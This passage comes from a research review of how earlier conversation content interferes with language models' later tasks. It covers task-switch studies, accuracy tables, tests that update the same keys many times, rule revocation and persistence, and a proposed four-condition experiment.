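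The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ were random and new for each sequence, so the model had to infer them from the examples. The $\sqrt3$ puts both kinds of output on the same scale.

There were three training orders:

- Sequential training used only linear functions in the first half and only quadratic functions in the second.
- Mixed training used linear functions in the first half and both kinds in the second.
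- Random training chose between the two kinds at every step from the beginning.

In the main test, the model received some linear examples, then some quadratic ones, and finally a quadratic query. The researchers used 13 counts between 0 and 20 for each kind, for a total of 169 combinations. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination, with new functions every time, and measured the average squared error.

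Under all three training orders, the error generally rose with the number of old linear examples and fell with the number of new quadratic ones. The first few quadratic examples helped the most. The models also needed more quadratic examples to recover when they had seen more linear ones. Without linear examples, the error was almost always close to zero once the models had more than two quadratic examples, so the models had learned the quadratic task itself.

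Recovery depended heavily on training order, with sequentially trained models recovering fastest and randomly trained models recovering least. After many linear examples, additional quadratic ones hardly helped the randomly trained models. But the sequential models may have recovered quickly because they were biased toward quadratic functions in general, having spent the whole second half of training on them. The reverse test supports this explanation, since the sequential models' errors were much higher when quadratic examples came first and the query was linear. Models from the other two training orders performed about equally in both directions.

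In one part of the grid, where the sequentially trained model had very few quadratic examples, putting a few examples from the old linear task before them reduced its error. This benefit disappeared with more quadratic examples. The researchers suspect that the linear examples pushed the model towards quadratic functions with small weights, which would make its predictions less extreme.

The researchers deliberately left switches out of all the training sequences to test how a model's learned procedure handles a change absent from training. This makes the result hard to attribute to attention. Each function has two unknown weights and the outputs contain no noise, so two examples determine the function and a third confirms it. When three or more examples include both kinds of function, almost no single function of either kind fits them all. Such a sequence practically never occurred in training,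 and nothing rewarded the model for ignoring the older part. Its errors may result from applying a learned procedure outside its training conditions, rather than from a limit of the architecture.

### A theory of several tasks in one prompt

Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, derive interference mathematically. Their model is a single layer of causal attention without softmax. The prompt contains $t$ linear regression tasks in order, each with its own weight vector $w_s$ and $M$ noiseless examples with normally distributed inputs. For a query $x$ about the latest task, the model predicts

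$$\hat y=x^{\top}\,\Gamma^{-1}\,\frac{1}{t(M+1)}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\sum_{i=1}^{M}x_{s,i}\,y_{s,i}$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ depends on the spread of the inputs and the length of the training prompts. The double sum gives every example the same weight, whether it belongs to the current task or an old one.

The expected squared error then has three parts. One is the error of the best possible linear predictor, which is zero when the labels are noiseless. The second is variance, which comes from having a limited number of examples. The third is bias, which comes from averaging over different tasks. With independent inputs of variance 1, long training prompts and many examples, the bias is

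$$\left\|\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s-w_t\right\|^2$$

The bias is the squared distance between the average task and the current one. For two tasks whose weight vectors have length 1, it is zero if the vectors are identical, 0.5 if they are perpendicular, and 1 if they are opposite, which is no better than always answering zero. With two inputs, the variance is about 0.12 for ten examples per task and 0.015 for a hundred. More examples of both tasks reduce the variance toward zero but leave the bias unchanged. Similar old tasks help because they add little bias and their examples reduce the variance.

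The theory also covers a return to an earlier task, but its explanation of this case conflicts with its formula. Li, Ding and Hu write that later tasks cause more forgetting when they resemble the earlier one. They measure forgetting by how much the prediction for the same query changes. But in their formula, the contributions of earlier and later tasks have opposite signs and almost cancel if all the tasks are identical, which implies that similar tasks should cause less forgetting.

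These results assume that the layer can't give some examples more weight than others based on how well they match. Softmax attention can do this, and a deeper network can compare examples before it uses them. To test whether the results apply more widely, Li, Ding and Hu trained GPT-2 models on regression. Earlier tasks reduced the error when the angle between the tasks' weight vectors was small and increased it when the angle was large. The effect of more examples was less consistent. In ordinary linear regression, the error on later tasks peaked at around three examples per task and then fell. In a version where most weights are zero, the error fell at first and later rose sharply. Both curves can fit a trade-off between variance and bias, so they are weak tests of the theory.

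Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, departed from the predicted pattern when it classified news articles after examples of sentiment classification. With one example of each task, the sentiment examples lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 58.0%. With 19 of each, accuracy was slightly higher with the sentiment examples (68.4%) than without them (66.8%). If the model had averaged all examples equally, the bias should have remained. It evidently learned to separate the tasks as the examples accumulated, at least when their labels were so different.

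### Training on sequences with switches

If much of the interference comes from the lack of switches in training, training with switches should reduce it. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained GPT-2-style transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which the weights of a linear function changed once, between the 10th and the 20th example. They then tested the models on 5,000 sequences in which the weights changed after the 12th example.

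Some models received no information about when the function would change. Right after the change, their error was almost ten times what it would have been with no examples, because they were still applying the old function. They recovered over the next few examples. At each step, they closely matched a Bayesian predictor that weights every possible change point by how well it explains the data. These models therefore stopped applying the old function about as fast as the evidence justified. Even the best possible learner would have made an error at the switch, so an error there doesn't by itself show a defect in the model.

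Information about the switch had the same effect as the "new task" cue in the earlier example. Models given the exact position in advance avoided the large error. Models given the signal only after the change made one bad prediction and then performed as well as the first group. Dudley and colleagues supplied the information through the position encoding, but a written cue could in principle work too if the model had learned its meaning in training.

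They also prove that a transformer can do this, and the construction shows why averaging over old examples need not cause interference. An attention head first spreads its weight evenly over everything so far, old and new. Multiplying this average by the number of examples gives a running total. Let $P_{t-1}$ be the total over all examples before the current one and $P_k$ the total up to a possible switch after example $k$. A later layer subtracts:

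$$A_k=P_{t-1}-P_k$$

The subtraction leaves only the contribution of examples after the switch. With eight old and five new examples, for instance, subtracting the total for the first eight from the total for all 13 leaves the total for the five new ones. The theory by Li, Ding and Hu describes a one-layer model without this subtraction, so the permanent bias in that model isn't a property of transformers in general. The construction needs more attention heads when there are more possible switch points, and it covers only one switch between linear tasks. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will produce them.

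Before the switch, models that weren't given its exact timing were also less accurate than models that were, because their predictions already had to allow for a change. Old examples can still be useful after a switch. In another experiment, the new weights were nearly the old ones with their signs reversed, and the model learned to use the old examples to predict the new function, as an ideal learner would.

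In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and recurrent networks on data with hidden switches. Both learned to approximate the best possible predictor. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) studied tasks that drift instead of switching abruptly. They found that gated linear attention, which can learn to give older inputs less weight, had lower errors on these tasks.

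None of these studies trained the same model on the same tasks with and without switches. Dudley and colleagues changed the weights of a linear function, whereas *When Context Sticks* changed the kind of function, and that change may be harder to recover from. Adding switches to the training sequences of *When Context Sticks* and repeating its grid would be a cleaner test. If the error after old examples dropped to the level of an ideal learner, training would be the main cause. If a large error remained, the architecture or the way the model learns would be more likely causes.

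Large language models fall somewhere between these small models. Genewein and colleagues suggest that hidden switches are an important feature of natural language, and ordinary documents change subject without warning. But documents also often return to an earlier subject or build on it, so training on them can favor models that keep using earlier material.

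## What happens when a conversation changes task

*When Context Sticks* found interference in small models trained only to predict numbers. To test chat models for it, researchers give a model several turns of one task, switch to a different task, and compare its answer with those it gives under other conditions. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first such study. Later studies have used longer conversations, images and newer models.

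### What the sensitivity measure captures

Gupta and colleagues measure sensitivity by taking the model's zero-shot answer (the one it gives with no history) and dividing its probability without the old conversation by its probability with it. Their measure, $\tau$, is the average logarithm of this ratio.

When Llama-2 7B judged film reviews after six turns of algebra, $\tau$ was 3.37. Since $e^{3.37}$ is about 29, the algebra made the zero-shot answer about 29 times less probable. The factor of 29 is a geometric average across reviews, so it could be 5 for one review and 170 for another.

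The model's accuracy fell by only 5.3% despite the factor of 29. The measure responds to any change in what the model would write, including new wording that leaves the answer correct. When the history contained six other film reviews, so that the task didn't switch, $\tau$ was higher, at 4.02, but accuracy rose by 2.5%. For algebra after algebra, $\tau$ reached 31.51, a factor of nearly 50 trillion, while average accuracy fell by only 1.4%. Factors this large are possible because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a history halves the probability of every token in a 45-token answer, the whole answer becomes 35 trillion times less probable.

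Gupta and colleagues also tried a version of the metric that uses the correct answer instead of the zero-shot answer. For Llama-2 7B on film reviews, this version stayed roughly flat as the history grew, so the correct answer kept about the same probability while the zero-shot answer became much less probable. They preferred the zero-shot version because it rose with the length of the history in both models they could measure. It also doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a company could apply it to live conversations. But a high value wouldn't show whether the history had made the response worse.

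### Accuracy after six turns of another task

The study used five datasets: news summarisation, questions about tweets, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. In the main results, the conversation history contained six requests from one dataset with their correct answers, so the model's own earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result. The four models were Llama-2 7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old.

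The tables show the change in accuracy relative to no history, with the study's error ranges. The task doesn't change in the first row of each table.

| New task: algebra (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After algebra | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |
| After summarisation | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| After film reviews | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
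| After tweet questions | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |

| New task: film reviews (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After film reviews | +3.0 ± 1.4 | +1.7 ± 1.1 | +2.5 ± 0.6 | +3.2 ± 0.5 |
| After summarisation | +0.1 ± 1.6 | −1.0 ± 2.4 | +1.8 ± 0.2 | −0.8 ± 0.6 |
| After algebra | −0.2 ± 1.3 | +0.8 ± 0.7 | −5.3 ± 0.2 | +1.3 ± 0.2 |
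| After tweet questions | −0.3 ± 3.4 | −1.0 ± 1.5 | +2.7 ± 0.5 | −1.2 ± 0.2 |

The algebra losses look large partly because they are relative and the test has only 99 questions. GPT-4 answered 58.6% of them correctly without history, so a 7.6% relative drop is about four questions. Suppose that, with history, it missed ten questions it had answered correctly without it, and correctly answered six it had missed. If each of those 16 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time.

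Mistral-7B's 22.6% drop amounts to about five questions. Its accuracy started at 21.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its results are weak evidence of what interferes with algebra. The results also differ between tables. An appendix table, also for six turns, shows no change for GPT-4 after summarisation. For GPT-3.5 after tweet questions, it shows a 6.5% gain, whereas the main table shows a 14.1% loss.

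The film-review results are more reliable because the test has about 1,070 reviews and all four models started between 87% and 92%. Most switches changed accuracy by less than 3%. The exception is Llama-2 7B, whose accuracy fell by 5.3% after algebra, meaning it classified about 50 fewer reviews correctly.

Some switches raised GPT-4's scores in the appendix, by 25.6% for tweet questions after film reviews and by 12.5% for summaries after algebra. These scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a history that makes the model write more briefly could raise them without improving its understanding.

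Gupta and colleagues first tested whether the average length of the old task's responses explains which switches do harm, and they report no correlation. However, in their algebra results, averaged over histories of three and six turns, both Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B did better the longer the responses in the history were. But this comparison covers only four history tasks, one of them algebra itself, and the film-review results show no such pattern.

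They then asked four chatbots to rank the tasks by similarity, but the rankings didn't explain much either. The chatbots rated film reviews the least similar to algebra, yet Llama-2 7B's algebra performance fell less after film reviews than after summarisation, and Mistral-7B's improved.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Some of the lost accuracy comes from answers that a scoring program can't read. Gupta and colleagues asked the models to put their choice between answer tags and then extracted it automatically. After a task switch, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B made more format errors on multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4 and Llama-2 7B made more on film reviews.

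Much larger losses of this kind appear in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025). Six models answered 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. In one condition, the earlier conversation was a collection of real chats between people and chatbots, and the instructions for the science question came directly before the question. In another, the earlier turns were quiz questions on subjects such as history and law, and the instructions appeared either only at the start or both at the start and before the science question.

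| Accuracy with 64,000 tokens of history (%) | No history | Real chats | Quiz, instructions at start only | Quiz, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.4 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.8 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 39.2 | 20.5 | 41.6 |

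Gemini Flash lost 73% of its accuracy when the instructions appeared only at the start. It scored 12.8%, about half the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its answers must have failed for some reason other than the model becoming worse at science. Hankache and colleagues read the responses and found that formatting was the most important cause. For example, models sometimes wrote their answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, against the instructions.

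Repeating the instructions recovered at least 85% of the loss for the GPT and Gemini models. This is surprising because every quiz answer in the history already had the right format.

The quiz condition changes the subject more than the task, because both parts consist of multiple-choice questions. The real chats are closer to a task switch, and they lowered accuracy by much less, on average 3.5% to 13% of the original score with the two longest histories. Larger models weren't reliably more robust than smaller ones from the same company. Newer models have since replaced all six.

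### Lost skill or missing help

Answer style also matters in *Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026), which tests models that accept both text and images. Its three text tasks are film reviews, multiple-choice maths and tweet questions. Its three image tasks are captioning and two sets of questions about pictures. The table shows how far scores fell when a text task followed five turns of an image task, or the reverse.

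| Change in score (%) | Text history, image task | Image history, text task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −35.5 | −4.5 |
| Gemma-3n | −42.7 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | −29.0 | −0.8 |
| Pixtral | −19.0 | −3.2 |

The effect of switching tasks depends strongly on which task comes first. In the most extreme case, three turns of maths cut GPT-4.1-mini's score on picture questions by 62.6%, while three turns of picture questions cut its maths score by 4.8%. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that a long text history overwhelms the models' processing of images.

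Their examples suggest a simpler cause for at least part of the loss: longer answers can fail the automatic comparison with the expected ones. After maths questions, GPT-4.1-mini's answers to picture questions grew from an average of 1.69 words to 3.69. In one case it answered "Yes, the leaves are large" instead of "yes" and was marked wrong.

This study measures changes relative to a history of the same task and has no condition without history. The baseline for picture questions is therefore a model that has just seen five examples of short answers. The text history may have damaged the model's ability to use images, or it may have failed to provide those helpful examples. Kawarada and colleagues chose this baseline so that both conditions would contain a conversation and the mere presence of one couldn't explain the difference.

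Gupta and colleagues' data show how much the baseline matters, because they include scores with no history and with same-task history. If Llama-2 7B's summarization score without history is set to 100, it scored 112 after six tweet questions and 259 after six other summaries. The tweet questions therefore raised the score by 12% compared with no history, but left it 57% below the score with same-task history. Under Kawarada and colleagues' method, that 57% gap would count as severe interference.

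A user deciding whether to open a new session needs to know how the model performs after a task switch compared with how it performs with no history. A comparison with same-task history combines any harm from the old task with the benefit of seeing examples of the new one.

Another difficulty with the image study is that the difference Kawarada and colleagues attribute to images includes some effect of answer format. They found that after five turns, performance fell 3.6 to 11.7 percentage points more, depending on the model, when a switch changed the type of input than when it didn't. Changing whether the task required reasoning had no significant effect, and changing the answer format had a significant effect only for GPT-4.1-mini, at 6.6 points. But every switch from text to picture questions also changed the answer format, because the picture questions require short answers and none of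 the text tasks do.

### The length of the history and its content

If a model performs worse after a different task than with no history, the old task isn't necessarily the cause, because any conversation might have had the same effect. To check this, Gupta and colleagues had Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B generate random exchanges and used those as the history. The random exchanges made no difference to accuracy on film reviews, but they changed both models' accuracy on algebra, Llama-2 7B's more than Mistral-7B's.

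They conclude that the change of task is the main cause of the losses. The film review results support this, since Llama-2 7B's accuracy on the reviews fell 5.3% after algebra and did not fall after random conversation. The algebra results don't support it, because random conversation also affected accuracy on algebra, and most of the large losses occurred on that task.

Hankache and colleagues varied the length of the conversation history. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.3% with 4,000 tokens of real chats, and was 45.8% with 64,000 tokens. If dilution were the main cause, accuracy should have kept falling as the history grew sixteenfold. They suggest that a short history is enough to change the answers a model was unsure of, while its more confident answers stay the same even after a long one.

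The content of the history affected scores for at least some models, even at equal length. With 64,000 tokens of history and the instructions directly before the question, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro each scored about five points higher after quiz questions than after real chats. Claude Sonnet scored about two points lower, which is within the variation between runs.

*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) used neutral filler of matched length as a control, which most of these studies lack. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of questions correctly with no added text, 82% with sentences from unrelated literature as filler, and 78% when irrelevant documents came first. Neither drop was statistically significant. Accuracy fell to 72% when irrelevant passages alternated with the relevant ones and made up 80% of the load. This evidence is weak, partly because three of the five models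 scored 0% in every condition, even with no added text, which raises doubts about the test itself. The irrelevant documents also weren't a finished task, since the model was never asked to do anything with them.

### Dropping or summarising old material

The drop in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 100% with one story to about 75% with eight, comes from *In-context Interference in Chat-based Large Language Models* (Coleman, Hurtado and Lomonaco, 2023). The researchers gave Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model, a series of short stories about where various people went. After each story, they asked it about all the stories so far.

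The stories averaged 19 tokens, so eight of them came to only about 150 tokens, which makes length an unlikely cause of the decline. Competition between the stories is more plausible, since they all contain the same kind of information, although Coleman and colleagues suspected that the model's earlier answers also interfered. Selection may explain part of the decline. They picked 50 stories that the model could answer correctly, and because its output was somewhat random, a few of those correct answers may have been luck.

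This is a small test of two remedies, although the task stays the same and every old story remains relevant. Coleman and colleagues first replaced earlier stories with summaries, and accuracy kept falling. They then deleted old stories and kept only six, which held accuracy steady even as they added many more. The second result may look better than it is because, as they point out, deleting a story also removes the model's chance to change its answer about it.

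Summaries can work better than this. In the 100-turn tests of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models had to track a changing state. Their accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns with the full history, but not with a verified summary of the current state. Verification may explain the difference, since an unchecked summary can omit or distort the one location needed to answer a later question. But the studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

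Both remedies require someone to know what the new task will need. In the running example, deleting the reporting session would remove the standard-library rule along with the date rule, just as a mask between the tasks would. A summary might keep both rules, but the date rule would then appear without the session that shows it was for the reports.

### When old material suggests a different rule

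None of these conversations contained an old rule that would give the wrong answer to the new request. The closest test is in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026), which is by a different team than the 2024 study. Its prompts contain no earlier conversation, but they place the target problem among others that follow different rules.

In one type of problem, the model sees pairs such as "nevada: ho" and "las vegas: !ho", and has to work out that the rule adds an exclamation mark at the front, then apply it to a new pair. Other problems in the same prompt use a different rule, such as adding "#" at the end. Five open models averaged 52.3% when those other problems were about different subjects, such as animals, and 21.0% when they were also about geography, with the same number of problems in both cases.

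Similarity reduced accuracy less in maths word problems, from 87.8% to 79.7%. In a third type of problem, where the model follows a chain of changes from one substance to another, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.8%. The question in these problems includes a substance that occurs in only one chain, so the model can identify which chain to follow.

Ambiguity partly explains the drop in the analogy problems. The subject seems to be the main clue to which rule applies, and that clue disappears when every problem is about geography. Choosing at random among the three possible rules would give 33%, and the models did worse. They may have followed the competing rules because more of the examples supported them.

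Gupta, Liu and Zou also use the term "task interference", but for a second task that the model does at the same time. In one version, counting how often the word "the" appears while solving a maths problem lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 82.2%. This doesn't show what happens after a task is finished.

The study tested newer models on real documents. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models had to find clauses in legal contracts. Their average score fell by 26.9 points to 47.5 as the number of passages in the prompt rose from one to 50. On questions about scientific papers, the average score fell by 22.0 points to 23.7 as the number of papers rose from one to seven. Both results concern irrelevant documents within a single request, and Gupta, Liu and Zou leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

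### A test with four arms

To separate these effects, a researcher could run the same new requests under four conditions, or arms:

- no history
- a neutral history with the same number of turns and tokens, unrelated to either task
- a history of the old task that contains no rule in conflict with the new request
- the same old-task history with one conflicting rule.

In the running example, the new request would be for the script that cleans the US sales file. The neutral history could be a conversation about gardening. The third arm would use the reporting session with a harmless rule, such as "headings in capitals", and the fourth would replace that rule with "dates as DD/MM/YYYY". The request has to include the fact that the file is from the US, or the first arm could fail for lack of information.

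Suppose the model writes 100 scripts in each arm, and 96, 93, 90 and 62 of them read the dates correctly. Having any conversation in the context would then lower accuracy by 3 points, the old task by another 3, and the conflicting rule by another 28. Comparing only the first and last arms would show a 34-point drop without separating these causes. Differences of 3 points are well within chance at this sample size, and measuring them with any confidence would take several hundred scripts per arm.

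The studies above suggest two precautions. The instructions should be in the same place in every arm, because moving them changed some of Hankache and colleagues' results more than the history did. The researcher should also count format errors separately from wrong answers. It would be safer to use two kinds of filler, because the earlier experiment with visible whitespace showed that no filler is perfectly neutral. A conversation in which the user explicitly revokes the old date rule before the new request would be a separate condition, because it tests whether the model follows the revocation.

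No study so far has had all four arms:

| Study | No history | Neutral history, equal length | Old-task history | Old task with conflicting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Yes | Partly: random exchanges, two models | Yes | No |
| Coleman and colleagues | Yes: one story alone | No | No: more of the same task | No |
| Hankache and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes: real chats or quiz questions | No |
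| Kawarada and colleagues | No: same-task history instead | No | Yes | No |
| Adapala | Yes | Yes | No: irrelevant documents | No |
| Gupta, Liu and Zou | Yes: one problem alone | No | No: other problems in one prompt | Partly: similar problems with another rule |

The neutral arm is practical even in long conversations. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) examines what happens when a model's earlier replies are missing from the history, and uses a length-matched control to check whether the shorter context alone explains the effect. The same control would work for an old task. Adding the conflicting rule would be just as easy, since the third and fourth arms differ by only one sentence.

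## Old facts and constraints that persist or disappear

An old date rule can spoil the cleaning script only if the model still acts on it. The simplest way to study this persistence is to give a model a value, replace it many times, and ask for the latest one. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier information disrupts the use of later information, and retroactive interference when later information disrupts the recall of earlier information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a memory test for proactive interference to language models.

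### Hundreds of values for one key

The prompts contain a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque" and "tools: hammer". Each of the 46 categories, called keys, receives between 3 and 400 values, and the entries for different keys are randomly interleaved. At the end, the model has to give the latest value of every key, which is always in the last entry for that key.

Accuracy falls roughly in line with the logarithm of $n$, the number of updates per key:

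$$A(n)\approx a-b\log_{10}n$$

Each tenfold increase in updates therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points, $b$, until it reaches zero. Mid-sized and large models both began with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates, the large models were still fairly accurate, but all but one of the mid-sized models had fallen to 0%. When the entries were in a fixed order instead of shuffled, however, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to nearly zero.

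More updates also make the prompt longer, so the decline could come from length alone. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the length constant, with either 125 or 350 updates for each of the 46 keys, and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys but less than 5% accurate when it had to report all 46, a difference that length can't explain. However, the number of old values per key was also constant, so the test measures the effect of reporting many keys at once and doesn't isolate the effect of old values. A cleaner test would fix both the length and the number of keys to report, and replace some of the old values with unrelated entries.

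More than a hundred outdated values per key barely hurt Llama 4 Maverick's performance when the prompt asked about only two keys and named them in advance. This is encouraging for ordinary sessions.

Most wrong answers were outdated values of the right key. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the latest one. With more updates, they gave much older values, and at the highest loads they increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the prompt. These errors fit the competition between similar tokens described earlier, but Wang and Sun didn't examine the models' internals.

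### The first value and the latest value

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models. Each of 46 keys appeared between 3 and 300 times, and the model was asked for either the key's first value or its latest.

Average accuracy on latest values fell from 94% with 3 appearances to 3% with 300. If the decline were exactly logarithmic, each doubling of appearances would lower accuracy by about 14 points. Accuracy on first values was also 94% with 3 appearances and was still 96% with 50, but fell to 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Over the whole range, every model did better on first values than on latest ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in people.

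Chattaraj and Raj conclude that transformers favour early text, but the layout may also have made the first values easier to find. The first values of all 46 keys are together at the start of the stream, while the latest ones are scattered among other updates near its end. To identify a value as the latest, a model must also establish that no newer one follows it.

They then classified 9,753 wrong answers about latest values, including some from 15 further models that hadn't completed every level. The model gave an earlier value of the same key in 56.1% of them, gave no value in 42.5%, and invented one in only 0.2%. Both studies find that a wrong value is usually an outdated one, but their results differ on how often models invent values at high loads.

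The averages obscure large differences between runs. With 200 or more appearances, accuracy on the latest values was above 85% in some runs and below 5% in others.

### Differences between models

To test whether larger models are less susceptible, both studies reduce each accuracy curve to one number, the area under the curve with the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. Among 30 open models in Wang and Sun's study, size and context length together explained 26% of the variation in this score, and only size had a significant effect. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, size explained 49% of the variation for first values but only 6% for latest values, which was not significant.

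The choice of models may explain some of this disagreement. Wang and Sun excluded closed models from this analysis because their sizes are uncertain, and reasoning models because they were too slow to finish most tests. Chattaraj and Raj's 39 models include both kinds, as well as more mixture-of-experts models. These use only part of their parameters for each token, so their total size overstates their capacity. Size leaves most of the variation unexplained in both studies.

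The differences between individual models are much larger. Out of a maximum of about 188 points, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170.3 for latest values and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 22.0. For first values, o1 had the top score.

GPT-5's score for first values looks wrong. It ties with o1's at 186.4 points, although GPT-5's accuracy with 300 appearances was 38% and o1's was 100%. If straight lines connect the results at the six tested levels, 38% at the last level limits GPT-5 to about 182 points, even with perfect results at the other five. This possible error doesn't affect the accuracy figures for latest values, but it is a reason not to rank models by small differences in these scores.

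### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun also inserted three kinds of messages into the stream: an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, an instruction to pay close attention to the updates that followed, and a notice that a new session was about to begin. None of them helped much. At 100 updates per key, the instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy.

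The instruction did change the models' wrong answers, and many models now gave a value from just before the instruction. The instruction repeats the key's name, which may have strengthened the match with neighboring entries, although Wang and Sun didn't test this.

Prompting models to first identify where the answer would be also left their accuracy about the same, even though they correctly located it at the end of the stream. In three of four comparisons, the reasoning version of a model did no better than the ordinary version.

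Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a made-up exchange partway through the stream, in which the user asked for the current values, received an answer, and then asked the model to track the remaining updates. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. Its accuracy still declined as the updates accumulated.

A session with two tasks contains this pattern, since the first task ends with an answer and the second begins with a new request. The boundary between the reporting script and the cleaning script may therefore be clearer to the model than an instruction to forget. But in Wang and Sun's test, everything before the boundary was out of date, so a model could do well by ignoring all of it. In the running example, a model that did this would also ignore the library rule, which still applies.

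### One explicit revocation

These results might suggest that models keep obeying a rule after the user withdraws it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested this directly in a small part of a larger study. In five scenarios, a user set a rule and later revoked or changed it, for example from ending each answer with "END" to ending it with "DONE". Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered every scenario under three conditions.

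| What the model received | Answers that followed the old rule |
|---|---|
| The dialogue alone | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
| The dialogue and an outdated record of active rules | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |
| The dialogue and an updated record | 0 of 35 (0%) |

With the dialogue alone, the models almost always dropped the old rule. But the sample is small. If the models actually kept the rule 10% of the time, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing them keep it at most once in 35 cases. The cases also come from only five scenarios, so they are less informative than 35 independent ones.

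In the condition that produced the 74.3% figure, the prompt contained a record that presented the old rule as still active. The models had two conflicting accounts of the current state and usually followed the record, so the figure doesn't show that the old text persisted by itself. Any software that carries an outdated summary or list of rules from one task to the next could cause the same error.

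Models handle a revocation well but do badly with long streams of updates, partly because a revocation leaves fewer old items to compete with the current one. A revoked rule is a single old item, while a key in Wang and Sun's test can have 399 old values. When there were few updates, the models did well in that test too.

A revocation also makes explicit that the old rule no longer applies, and often includes its replacement. In a stream of updates, only the latest entry's position shows that it is current. Finally, the model has to apply one rule after a revocation, but has to give 46 values at once in the update tests. The result for Llama 4 Maverick suggests that the number of values required at once makes a large difference.

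Wang and Sun's instructions to forget failed, so an explicit statement isn't always enough. A session in which a user changes the date format ten times falls somewhere between the two tests, and neither test shows how many changes it takes before models start to confuse the formats.

### When nobody revokes the rule

In the running example, the user asks for a new script for a US file without withdrawing the DD/MM/YYYY rule. Zhu and Yuan's test doesn't cover this case because all its changes are explicit. They define a persistent rule as one that stays binding until the user updates or revokes it. Under a literal reading of that definition, day-first dates in the cleaning script would count as correct.

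They do allow for a rule that the user limits to one task. Their example, "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants", expires with the search. The date rule has no stated limit, so the model has to infer one from the new file.

Implicit changes are harder to test than explicit revocations because the researcher has to decide in advance whether the old rule should still apply, and people may reasonably disagree about some rules. After a user explicitly revokes a rule such as ending every answer with "END", a program can check whether the model still follows it.

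One solution is to use only clear cases. For the date rule, the file could include 03/14/2026, which can't be day-first. The test would also need tasks in which an old rule clearly still holds, such as when the user has said the computer can't install add-ons. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by dropping every old rule at each new request.

### Valid rules that disappear

Zhu and Yuan's main experiment tests for the opposite failure, in which a model stops following a rule that still applies. They gave each model one rule, continued the conversation with related requests, and checked between turns 3 and 12 whether the model answered the request and obeyed the rule. The success rate over 125 checks ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The average barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

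In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule when asked about it in a separate copy of the conversation, so the information was available but didn't control its answer. This resembles Wang and Sun's finding that models could say where the latest value was and still give the wrong one.

A longer test with six of the models shows that such failures needn't be related to a rule's age. At turn 50, the models could always state their numerical rules but obeyed them only 79.2% of the time. All five failures involved counting something in the model's own answer, such as the number of words, so the models may simply have miscounted.

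The study reports an overall score of 98.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the model's scores for the five types of rule average 89.0%. These two figures should be the same, so the comparison between types of rule is unreliable.

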